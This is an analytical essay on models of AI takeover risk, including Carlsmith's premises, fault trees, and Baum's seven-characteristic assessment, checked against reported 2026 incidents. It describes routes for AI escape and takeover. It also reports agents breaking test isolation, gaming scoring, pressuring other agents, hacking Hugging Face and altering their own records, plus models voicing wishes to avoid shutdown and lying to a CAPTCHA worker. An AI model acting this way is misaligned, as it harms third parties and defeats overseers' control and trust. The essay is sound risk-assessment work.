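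He began by arguing that an AI much too weak to gain a decisive strategic advantage could still do terrible damage. He called this lesser power a "major strategic advantage" and set the threshold at a catastrophe that kills around ten million people. This threshold is well below the end of civilization, so his chapter covers more events than GCRI's definition does.

An AI could reach that level through a takeoff, alone or as part of a group. It could also be exceptionally good at one crucial thing, such as biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people. Or people could gradually hand power to AIs without any takeoff. The AI would also need the freedom to act. It might escape, or its owners might release it because they want the profit, fear a competitor, think confinement is cruel or wrongly trust it. Even a confined AI could be in charge if people followed all its advice.

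This led Sotala to doubt that confinement would be enough. One careful team might contain its AI for years, but that does little good if another team releases a similar AI for profit. A safety plan therefore has to address people's reasons for releasing an AI as well as the AI's ability to escape.

But Sotala's scenarios contain ANDs too. A catastrophe requires an AI that is capable enough, free enough and willing to act against people. The routes also overlap, since nearly all of them require someone to build AGI. Suppose the five 10% routes from the earlier example all depend on one event with a 20% chance, and each has a 50% chance once it happens. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one occurring drops from 41% to 19%. Shared causes make it less likely that at least one route occurs, and more likely that every step in a chain occurs, than if the events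 were independent.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain comes from Open Philanthropy, a large funder much richer than these groups. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written while Carlsmith worked there, sets out an argument in six premises. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion.

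Each premise has a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, and all of them concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
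| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Barrett and Baum had assumed that losing control is not a catastrophe in itself, so they would have needed another condition at the point where Carlsmith has his sixth premise.

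The two 40% figures lower the total the most. On the third premise, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power under any circumstances, but developers need only one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so people might still get the problem under control afterward.

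Unlike ASI-PATH, his chain doesn't require an AI that improves itself, so it also covers systems that people build through ordinary engineering.

Carlsmith put little trust in the number. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put his own figures into the argument before looking at Carlsmith's. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, then decided that about 4% was more accurate. The two men's estimates are close, but both came from the small community that had developed the argument.

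In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gave no figures for the separate premises. Because the model multiplies the premises' probabilities, small changes or errors in the same direction can change the total a lot. Raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would give 10.4%, though none of them rises by more than 12 percentage points.

### Whether multiplying stages biases the answer

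Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people who break an event into many stages and multiply the stages' probabilities usually get a number that is too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each one, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

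One cause of the error is that clearing one hurdle is evidence that a candidate will clear the next. Suppose there was a 50% chance that Trump was a very strong candidate, with a 90% chance of clearing each hurdle, and a 50% chance that he was a weak one, with a 10% chance of clearing each. Beforehand, his chance of clearing any given hurdle is 50%. But his chance of clearing all six is 27%, because a candidate who has cleared the first few is almost certainly a strong one.

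Carlsmith discussed this problem and two others. People hesitate to call anything 95% likely, so each premise they add tends to lower the result. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, which makes the product a lower bound. He tried to correct for the number of premises by rewriting the argument with three, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this is weak evidence, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

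Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied using the three-step version. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* contains his figures and Carlsmith's point-by-point answers.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total if he adopts Soares's figure for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 35% | 95% | 12% |
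| Deployed systems disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% | 22% |
| **Total** | **5%** | **77%** | |

Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's, although both multiplied probabilities for the same three steps. Most of the gap comes from their different beliefs about AI. Soares thought a sufficiently capable AI could invent something like microscopic machines that kill everyone at once, leaving no time to respond. Carlsmith expected smaller failures first, with a chance to learn from them. Soares gave humanity a 23% chance of avoiding catastrophe, mostly because AI might take longer to arrive than he expected.

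He also thought the format had affected Carlsmith's figures. If someone who wants to seem open-minded puts every step near 50%, six steps give a catastrophe a chance of 1.6% and three give it 12.5%, whatever the subject. Rewriting the argument in terms of survival, as Carlsmith had also done, changes nothing if survival only needs one step to fail. Soares wanted to see a chain on the other side, in which several things have to go right. For example, humanity might survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. He gave these illustrative odds of 50%, 75% and 60%:

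0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225.

On these figures, humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving to 2070. The multiplication works the same way as Carlsmith's, but the result makes catastrophe look likely.

Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity always survives when all three conditions hold, and has a 30% chance of surviving when any is missing, its overall chance rises from 22.5% to 46%.

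The same test applies to Carlsmith's chain. He added only a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his premises. If there is still a 20% chance of catastrophe when a premise fails, his total rises from 5% to 24%. He doubted that the chance was anywhere near that high, because almost any story of AI taking power involves capable systems, strong reasons to build them and a difficult safety problem. Soares expected more surprises that would make a premise false without reducing the danger.

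Carlsmith also argued that some events do require many things to happen. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterward be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Nobody should object to multiplying probabilities in such a case. In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that not breaking a claim into stages can hide how many conditions it contains. He thought that if one factor, such as Trump's strength as a candidate, drives several stages, the analyst should make it a separate premise.

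Soares agreed that some arguments are naturally chains and others aren't, but he still thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. Eli Lifland, later one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, made a related criticism in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how it could avoid one. A world that avoided catastrophe until 2070 but still had dangerous AI and no reliable way to control it would meet Carlsmith's standard but not Lifland's.

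Yudkowsky and Soares are right that long chains of stages encourage low estimates, but counting the stages doesn't show whether an estimate is too low, or by how much. A comment on *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* describes a later workshop where participants thought Carlsmith's structure leaned toward optimism but warned against simply switching to a pessimistic chain. It is better to work through both kinds of chain and find the assumption that makes their results differ. Here, that assumption is mostly about how much warning people will get and how well they will respond.

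### Models with both kinds of gate

ASI-PATH combines required conditions with alternative ways to meet them. AND gates at the top join its six conditions, so the top resembles Carlsmith's argument. Below them are mostly OR gates, because any kind of seed AI is enough, and any of several failures can ruin an attempt to make its goals safe. A skeptic who saw only part of the model could accuse Barrett and Baum of multiplying conditions to get a small number, or of piling up ways to fail.

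The answer can then fall anywhere between the two extremes. Suppose a catastrophe requires two conditions, and each can come about through any of five independent routes with a 10% chance. Each condition has a 41% chance, and the catastrophe has a chance of

0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.17.

Baum and colleagues calculated their 2017 estimate of 25% by multiplying only three probabilities from the top layer, which limited how far the product could fall.

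A team led by David Manheim, Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander built the most elaborate model of the period. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarizes it. The team expanded a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah into a linked map of disputed questions about AI. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year, though several team members were volunteers.

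An arrow on the map means that the answer to one question affects the probability of another, whether or not one causes the other. For example, whether advanced AIs will pursue goals as agents affects whether they are likely to modify themselves. That affects how fast a takeoff could be, which affects the risk. One question can also affect several parts of the map. Rapid progress leaves people less time to correct a misbehaving AI and makes it easier for the leading project to outgrow its rivals. Carlsmith's list of premises doesn't include a shared cause like this separately, though he could take it into account when estimating the probability of each premise.

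*Modeling failure modes of high-level machine intelligence*, a post by the team, explains the map's paths to catastrophe. The team uses "high-level machine intelligence" to mean AI that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all economically useful work with information. Misaligned AI requires that someone builds AI of this kind, that nobody has found a way to align it in advance, and that people can't correct it as they go. Such an AI could then gain a decisive strategic advantage by acting before it has rivals, by defeating them, or by joining a coalition. Governments, laws and other AIs also have to fail to stop it.

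One branch covers an AI project that takes over through growth alone. Suppose the project accounts for 1% of the world economy and doubles in size every month while the rest of the economy stays the same size. It has to grow 99-fold to match the rest of the world, which takes about 6.6 doublings. If its nearest competitor is more than seven months behind, it will control over half the world's output before anyone catches up. The researchers treat half as a cautious upper limit on the share needed for a takeover, since Hitler and Napoleon gained power without first owning most of their countries' wealth.

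Unlike ASI-PATH, the map also has routes on which no AI or coalition gains such an advantage. AIs might slowly steer civilization off course by pursuing poor substitutes for what people want. Many AIs that seek influence might take power together after society comes to depend on them. Or AIs might do exactly what their owners ask, while competition between the owners destroys most of what people value. Fixing every technical flaw would not prevent that last outcome, nor would it stop the people running the leading project from using a well-behaved AI to cause a catastrophe.

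The team acknowledged that the model uses overly black-and-white logic, doesn't let people recover from a temporary loss of control, and leaves out worlds in which some AIs are aligned and others aren't. This last omission matters because aligned AIs might help defend people against the rest. The software could accept probabilities, but the team left most of the work of collecting them from experts for later. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described both the structure of such scenarios and the numbers in them as contested.

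### What to do about a chain or many routes

The structure also affects which precautions look best. Halving any one of Carlsmith's probabilities cuts his total from 5.1% to 2.6%, so the best target is whichever premise is easiest to change. With five separate routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance, closing one completely only lowers the total risk from 41% to 34%, while a weaker measure that halves the chance of all five lowers it to 23%.

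Carlsmith deliberately did not discuss which precautions to take, but his reasoning suggests some. He worried that safe systems might cost more or do less than risky ones, so careful developers would fall behind. Cheaper safety methods or agreements that bind everyone would reduce that disadvantage. He also hoped that early accidents would lead to recalls, laws and treaties, as nuclear accidents had led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. That would help only if the accidents came early enough and people fixed the underlying problem.

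The MTAIR team did not rank the proposals for safety research, because it often couldn't tell how a proposal was supposed to prevent a catastrophe, so it asked researchers to explain. One proposal was to build a powerful AI out of many weaker ones that people could trust. On the team's map, this works only if it is ready in time, keeps up with less careful methods and trains the AI toward the right objective. If each condition has an independent 50% chance of being met, the proposal has a one-in-eight chance of working. Soares had this kind of chain in mind, where safety depends on several things going right. But researchers can pursue more than one proposal, and if five each have an independent one-in-eight chance, the chance that at least one works is 49%.

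## The 2024 assessment of takeover by language models, tested against later events

GCRI's fault tree, ASI-PATH, began with a hypothetical AI. In July 2024, in a paper for the journal *Risk Analysis*, Baum completed the institute's first assessment of AI systems already in use. It covered large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and write replies to their users. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made some people fear that such a model, or one of its near successors, could take over the world and kill everyone. Others called this fear hype, or a distraction from existing problems such as bias and misinformation.

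Baum, who did not set out to defend either side, argued that an event this severe deserves analysis even if every expert thinks it very unlikely, because the experts could be wrong. If the risk turned out to be low, people would have a better reason to concentrate on the other problems.

### Two takeovers and a formula

In a takeover catastrophe, AI systems take control of the world, so that people can no longer shut them down, and then use that control with catastrophic results. Baum concentrated on the takeover, since how AI systems would use control matters only if they gain it.

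Baum adapted the two standard takeover stories to language models. In the rapid version, a single model takes over to get better at choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word), which is what its training rewards. It turns the world's resources into a giant factory for choosing tokens, and everyone dies as a side effect. In the gradual version, the kind that ASI-PATH leaves out, companies hand over industrial, military and infrastructure computers to the models. Human oversight lapses, and the models behave more and more erratically until people lose the resources they need to survive. Baum offered both stories as illustrations and warned readers not to take them as predictions.

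He then listed seven characteristics that an AI might need. The first six are capabilities from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the seventh covers what the AI would do with them. They go into a simple formula:

R = P<sub>T</sub>(C1…C6) × P<sub>K</sub>(C7)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe, and C1 to C7 are the characteristics. P<sub>T</sub> is the probability that the AI is able to take over, and P<sub>K</sub> is the probability of catastrophe given that ability. For example, if P<sub>T</sub> were 2% and P<sub>K</sub> were 50%, R would be 1%. Baum gave no figures of his own.

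Baum also didn't multiply the six capabilities together, because they can support one another. An AI good at deceiving people can trick someone into revealing a password, and one that earns money can buy more computing power. So a weakness in one area might not rule out a takeover, though Baum found it hard to imagine an AI taking over without skill at strategy.

P<sub>K</sub> is easy to get wrong because it applies only to AIs able to take over, and good behavior by weaker models is poor evidence about it. Suppose 10% of future models have that ability, half of those have dangerous goals, and none of the weaker models do. A survey of all the models would find dangerous goals in 5%. The correct risk is 10% × 50%, or 5%, but using the survey's figure for P<sub>K</sub> would give 10% × 5%, or 0.5%.

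### What Baum found in 2024

| Characteristic | What it would let an AI do | Evidence in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence amplification | Increase its own cognitive abilities | Some self-improvement, in narrow subjects |
| 2. Strategizing | Plan toward distant goals against intelligent opponents | Failure at simple planning tasks |
| 3. Social manipulation | Get people to help it, knowingly or not | Some skill at deception |
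| 4. Hacking | Exploit flaws in computer systems against people's wishes | Useful to human hackers and defenders |
| 5. Technology research | Invent things that give it power over people | Useful to human scientists, but unreliable |
| 6. Economic productivity | Earn money, or make human workers unnecessary | Higher productivity, but large losses for developers |
| 7. Dangerous goals | Try to take over, with catastrophic results | Unclear |

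The best evidence for self-improvement came from experiments in which models wrote their own training material. In one, researchers had models write a million programming problems with solutions. Training the models on these problems made them better at programming. The idea came from AlphaZero, an AI that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. But human researchers with enormous computing budgets were still producing the leading models. Baum wrote that it would be a much bigger concern if existing models did most of the leading-edge research on new ones.

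The models' most important weakness was strategy. For example, researchers had asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, such as "Alice likes Bob". Even after a hint to use a noun, a verb and a noun, it answered "We need both to survive", which makes no sense reversed. Models had sometimes written about wanting to avoid being shut off, a desire theorists had long expected in an AI with ambitions. Baum thought the models might only be imitating their training text.

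The models did better at deceiving people. In a well-known test, a model persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that keeps bots off websites) by claiming to have poor eyesight. In a game where one player secretly kills the others, more advanced models were better at playing the killer. But models also invented facts and missed the point of questions. For example, when Goertzel asked ChatGPT how to manage the creation of a new universe, it gave advice suited to running a small business.

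For hacking and research, Baum distinguished between a tool and an independent actor. Models could help people test computer systems for weaknesses or study molecules, but a takeover would require an AI to do such things by itself and for its own purposes. Some of the tools were also unreliable. Meta withdrew its scientific model Galactica after three days because it made up science.

The evidence on goals was mixed. A model whose only goal is to choose tokens has no need for humans. But a model that only recognizes patterns in text may lack any concept of a world to take over, in which case it probably couldn't take over. Baum's website now describes the models of 2024 as falling short on all seven characteristics, but the paper left the seventh open.

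Baum concluded that the models of the time had a low, perhaps very low, probability of being able to take over. The probability was not zero, because the models might have undiscovered abilities or be hiding some, and because nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires. According to his summary for GCRI, they fell furthest short on intelligence amplification, strategizing, hacking and technology research.

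### Doubts about future models

Baum was less sure about what would come next. Models had improved mainly because developers used more data, more computing power and larger networks, and all three might hit limits. By one projection, developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. Computing costs were growing so fast that they would eventually exceed what a large company or even a government could pay. Models could write more training text, but training on it might make them drift from human language or human values.

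Baum also leaned toward the view that deep learning, the method behind these models, had fundamental limits, though experts disagreed about whether it could ever produce every kind of intelligence. Such limits would mean that bigger models eventually stop getting more dangerous. He drew the risk as a curve that rises with a model's size and then levels off, and he drew it by hand to show how little anyone knew about its shape. Earlier models had surprised their own developers with new abilities, so he did not rule out that the curve would flatten only at a high level of risk. He thought the most likely danger might come from combining a language model with other software that made up for its weaknesses. Meta, for example, had combined one with a planning program to play the strategy game Diplomacy.

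GCRI had long promoted expert elicitation, but here Baum advised caution about it because there may be no real experts on when a model will gain a given ability or how likely it is to take over.

Some people wanted a worldwide halt to new models, enforced by airstrikes on data centers if necessary. Baum thought current models were too far from takeover to justify this, and pointed out that it could start a nuclear war, which is also a global catastrophe. He recommended watching for significant gains in the seven characteristics, which could trigger tougher measures, including a halt to research until people had resolved the danger. They would have to act early, because after a takeover it would be too late. In the meantime, he favored measures that had other benefits too, such as stronger institutions for governing AI.

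He did not define "significant". He kept the descriptions of the seven characteristics short, partly because a detailed list could help someone build a dangerous AI. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves governments without a threshold, so two people can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a warning sign has appeared.

### How much of AI research AI now does

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff for 11 weeks. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the best available evidence on intelligence amplification. METR estimated that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts because of this estimate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using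 AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's own index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It very tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. Staff mostly used AI as an assistant, and people still ran the research, but METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more by itself. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings. He noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

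These figures allow a rough check of Baum's condition. If progress used to run at one unit a year and now runs at two, and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra unit, then AI's added help accounts for 0.8 of the two units, or 40% of current progress. At METR's low estimate of the speed-up, 1.3 times, the share would be about 18%, and at its high estimate, 3 times, about 53%. The calculation leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025. AI probably wasn't doing most of the research in October 2026, but it was much closer to doing so than anything Baum described two years earlier.

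In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported a far bigger effect, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. Another reason to distrust impressions of speed is that METR timed experienced programmers in early 2025 and found that AI made their tasks take 19% longer. A year later METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding programmers up, but could barely measure by how much, because many of them now ran several AI agents at once and lower pay had affected who took part.

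METR's estimate for Anthropic could be wrong in either direction. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate general progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw nothing in data, algorithms or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

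Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. McCandlish said that publishing it would show competitors how to go faster. The company's earlier accounts had been too reassuring. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusions about this risk in a February report, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before AI could do all the research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

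### Planning and manipulation

The models of 2026 can plan well enough to organize one another. In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. Over the next few days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

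Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scoring. One agent became a sort of manager and gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, and some of those agents passed work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this manager. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have.

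Yet the agents badly misread their situation. Greenblatt (2026) recounts in a shorter post that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. They thought it was useless because they believed the scoring system would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the cheat would have worked, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the check they imagined. They could organize a complicated project, but they were poor at finding out what obstacles they faced, an ability Baum had included in his definition of strategizing.

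METR had earlier found a similar mix of ability and weakness when it studied agents working inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations without permission but could not make them hard to shut down, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. A lasting sabotage campaign against a whole company would have taken human experts months. METR expected that, by the end of the year, agents would manage weeks-long projects without supervision.

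The July records also contain some evidence of social manipulation, but the targets were other agents. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents that could do little more on their own tasks and persuading them, sometimes with heavy pressure, to run the risky experiments. One recruiter argued that its target had no score left to lose and could save hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues saw several of the recruited agents crash or end their own runs while giving the group useful information.

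The CAPTCHA story involved one lie to one worker. Recruiting many helpers takes more organization, but the recruits were agents that faced the same faulty test and were mostly working toward the same result as the recruiters. Neither case is evidence that an AI could manipulate a government or deceive a large group of people for months.

### Hacking without human direction

In 2024, hacking was the clearest case of people using a model as a tool. By late 2025 that was changing. That autumn, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents in a spying campaign and that the agents had done 80% to 90% of the work themselves, according to The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026). People still chose the targets and wanted the information.

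OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, mainly to learn how the test was scored and less to steal answers. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and wrong, but most went along because it might help the group. Of 533 agents that were active when it began and had been in contact with the others for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in. At least one refused, and it called the plan malicious, according to a passage quoted under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* in an online discussion of the findings.

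Baum had said the specific worry was an AI that hacks to escape its limits and seize resources for its own ends. The agents did escape their limits, run code on another company's servers, and use computing resources that belonged to someone else. However, they had the narrow goal of getting a passing score. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. Activity had already dropped by then because a large group of agents had stopped running the day before, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine.

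The investigation lasted only six days, and the three investigators relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long records, some of which the agents had altered in places. They could not question the main model involved. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One reader complained that OpenAI had taken full credit for an independent investigation on very restrictive terms. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI's cooperation, but admitted they had considered whether harsh findings would discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

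Besides the Hugging Face attack, Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) lists other incidents that Anthropic disclosed at about the same time. By October, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia that year, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

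Hacking is therefore the characteristic that has changed most clearly. Models can now carry out an attack independently, which Baum distinguished from helping with one. But a takeover would require them to keep control of essential systems while skilled people, with AI of their own, tried to remove them. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, predicts that AI will strengthen cyberdefense as well as attacks, but says the costs may favor the attackers.

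### Inventions, money and goals

Technology research has progressed most clearly in AI itself, where models now help design their successors. This is also intelligence amplification. Baum's definition of technology research was stricter, since it required an AI to lead the development of technologies that give it power over people. The agents in July met that definition in a small way by writing their own hacking tools. Nothing comparable has happened with physical technology. Unlike writing software, developing a new physical weapon takes a laboratory, as well as materials and many failed experiments.

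The economics have also changed since Baum doubted that language models would ever make enough money. Revenue from the leading models more than quintupled in a year, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). AI investment in 2026 was on course to exceed the output of one of the world's 30 largest economies. However, the developers were still spending much more than they earned.

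That revenue belongs to companies, while Baum's sixth characteristic is about AI improving its own position. METR's spring assessment found no evidence of agents funding themselves, according to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*. So the revenue is weak evidence for a rapid takeover. It matters much more for a gradual one, in which AI needs no money of its own because companies keep giving it more to run. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence but expects something like this gradual loss of power, as he explains to Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*. An analyst would need to measure how hard it would be to remove the AI, and revenue figures don't show that.

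Nobody has found a model with the goal of turning the world into a token factory, and METR saw no sign of a drive for long-term power in its spring assessment. But in the July attack, agents broke into a company to help them pass a test, which shows that harmful behavior doesn't require an evil or exotic goal. Baum had dismissed the early signs of such behavior as possibly just text, but that explanation doesn't work for agents that act on what they write.

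It remains unclear what these incidents imply about P<sub>K</sub>. An agent that breaks rules for a better score might do far worse things with more power, or it might pursue no goal after the test ends, and the investigators were not allowed to study which is true.

### What Baum has changed and what he still holds

Baum has written three commentaries on AI since the paper. In *Parsing AI risk in early 2025*, from April 2025, he noted how sharply the experts disagreed and explained his own skepticism with the "bags of heuristics" theory. It holds that a language model relies on a huge collection of rules of thumb, each useful in some situations, and has no coherent understanding of the world. If so, a model should struggle in situations very unlike its training, presumably including world conquest.

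Some of the limits Baum thought possible in 2024 have not appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. Models that reason before they answer were improving two to three times as fast as those that don't. Neither a shortage of text nor the cost of computing had stopped this acceleration by late 2026. Progress could still plateau, but Baum's curve was rising, and METR's results suggest it had become steeper.

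The heuristics theory is harder to test. If bags of heuristics can organize a hacking campaign that lasts for days, the theory offers little reassurance, but it could still be right about where models fail. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in OpenAI's training since May, so their teamwork in July may have been partly a learned habit. Their elaborate response to an imaginary safeguard also seems to fit a system with many skills and a poor grasp of its surroundings, although human organizations respond this way too.

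The later commentaries focus more on politics. In *AI risk and strategy, early 2026*, published in April, Baum described the past year's progress in AI as mixed and proposed a strategy that allowed for the difficult political situation in the United States. *Reflections on mid-2026 AI-cyber risk and governance*, published in July, discussed the recent security incidents and the American policy response. The same month, he welcomed public opposition to data centers, which he thinks is changing policy and hurting AI companies' business models.

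This is a change from 2024, when he wanted to hold off on aggressive measures until warning signs appeared. Opposition to data centers slows AI down whether or not any signs have appeared. It is also far less dangerous than airstrikes, so it fits his older preference for measures that don't create new dangers.

His view of takeover has changed less. In a list of work on his website that runs to August 2026, he still considers an imminent takeover unlikely, with "some worrying uncertainty". METR published its assessment of Anthropic three months later.

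### The case that the warning signs have appeared

Baum asked people to watch for significant gains in the seven characteristics. Models have since made large gains in the four where he found them weakest, and these would have counted as significant by almost any 2024 standard. Agents now organize long projects, hack without being told to, and do a growing share of the research on their successors.

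The acceleration matters most, because it shortens the time left to respond to everything else. If the gap between current models and models capable of takeover amounts to ten years of progress at the old pace, it would close in five years at twice that pace. If the pace also doubled again every year, the gap would close in two and a half. Nobody knows the real size of the gap, which is a reason to start responding early.

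Even METR's team, which was closest to the evidence, had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models more than what it had seen from current ones.

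Outsiders may also see the signs late. The estimated speed-up at Anthropic was about 1.7 times with only public models and 1.9 times with unreleased ones included. Baum's 2024 method relied on published research, so anyone who still uses it is assessing older models than the ones that matter and depends on companies to voluntarily disclose information about newer ones.

### The case that takeover remains unlikely

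A takeover would require far more than breaking into computers. AI would have to keep its own computers running and powered while governments tried to stop it, and no incident so far has come close to testing that. The agents in July were numerous and skilled and had several days, but they didn't get the passing scores they sought, and their victim shut them out. METR found in the spring that agents couldn't resist a determined shutdown. That finding is too early to cover the newest models, but the summer's events didn't contradict it.

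There is also no sign of an AI with the goal of ruling. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article whose authors claim no expertise in AI, sees little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, and worries more about criminals and governments using AI as a tool. An AI wouldn't need free will to take over, only a goal and the ability to pursue it, so the objection about volition is weaker than it seems. But the agents' narrow goal does matter, because it gave them no reason to hold on to Hugging Face's servers after the test.

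Skill on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier real-world tasks, either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of software that hospitals used to predict sepsis, partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it. The software did well in testing but failed in practice, when it had to make the prediction before the doctor prescribed the antibiotics. METR's measure of progress has the same kind of limitation, and world conquest is a very poorly specified task.

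GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* adds that the people predicting extinction are vague about how it would happen, and that companies planning to go public gain from making their products sound all-powerful. The complaint about vagueness is fair, though a much smarter opponent would by definition be hard to predict. The argument about hype fits the recent evidence poorly. Baum observed in 2024 that companies usually play down their products' dangers, and METR found that Anthropic's public report did this.

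The two cases are compatible because one is about how fast things are changing and the other is about how far they still have to go. Current models probably can't take over the world. But Baum advised responding to the change, and by that standard it was time to consider tougher measures by the autumn of 2026. Some people in the industry agreed. OpenAI announced in September that it would pause training of its most advanced models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea because the United States might lose its lead over China.

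## Fault trees and risk models in current AI risk assessment

When Barrett and Baum published ASI-PATH, no law required a developer to work out how its AI might cause a disaster. Since 2023, researchers have been adapting fault trees and related methods for companies and regulators, and some rules now explicitly call for risk modeling. The new models mostly cover existing AI, and many concern harms much less severe than the end of civilization.

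### What laws and company frameworks require

The clearest requirement is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories that develop the most advanced models agree to model how their AI could contribute to four kinds of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control. They should use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these and that experts haven't agreed on any. A company could presumably comply with a fault tree, a Bayesian network or a careful written scenario.

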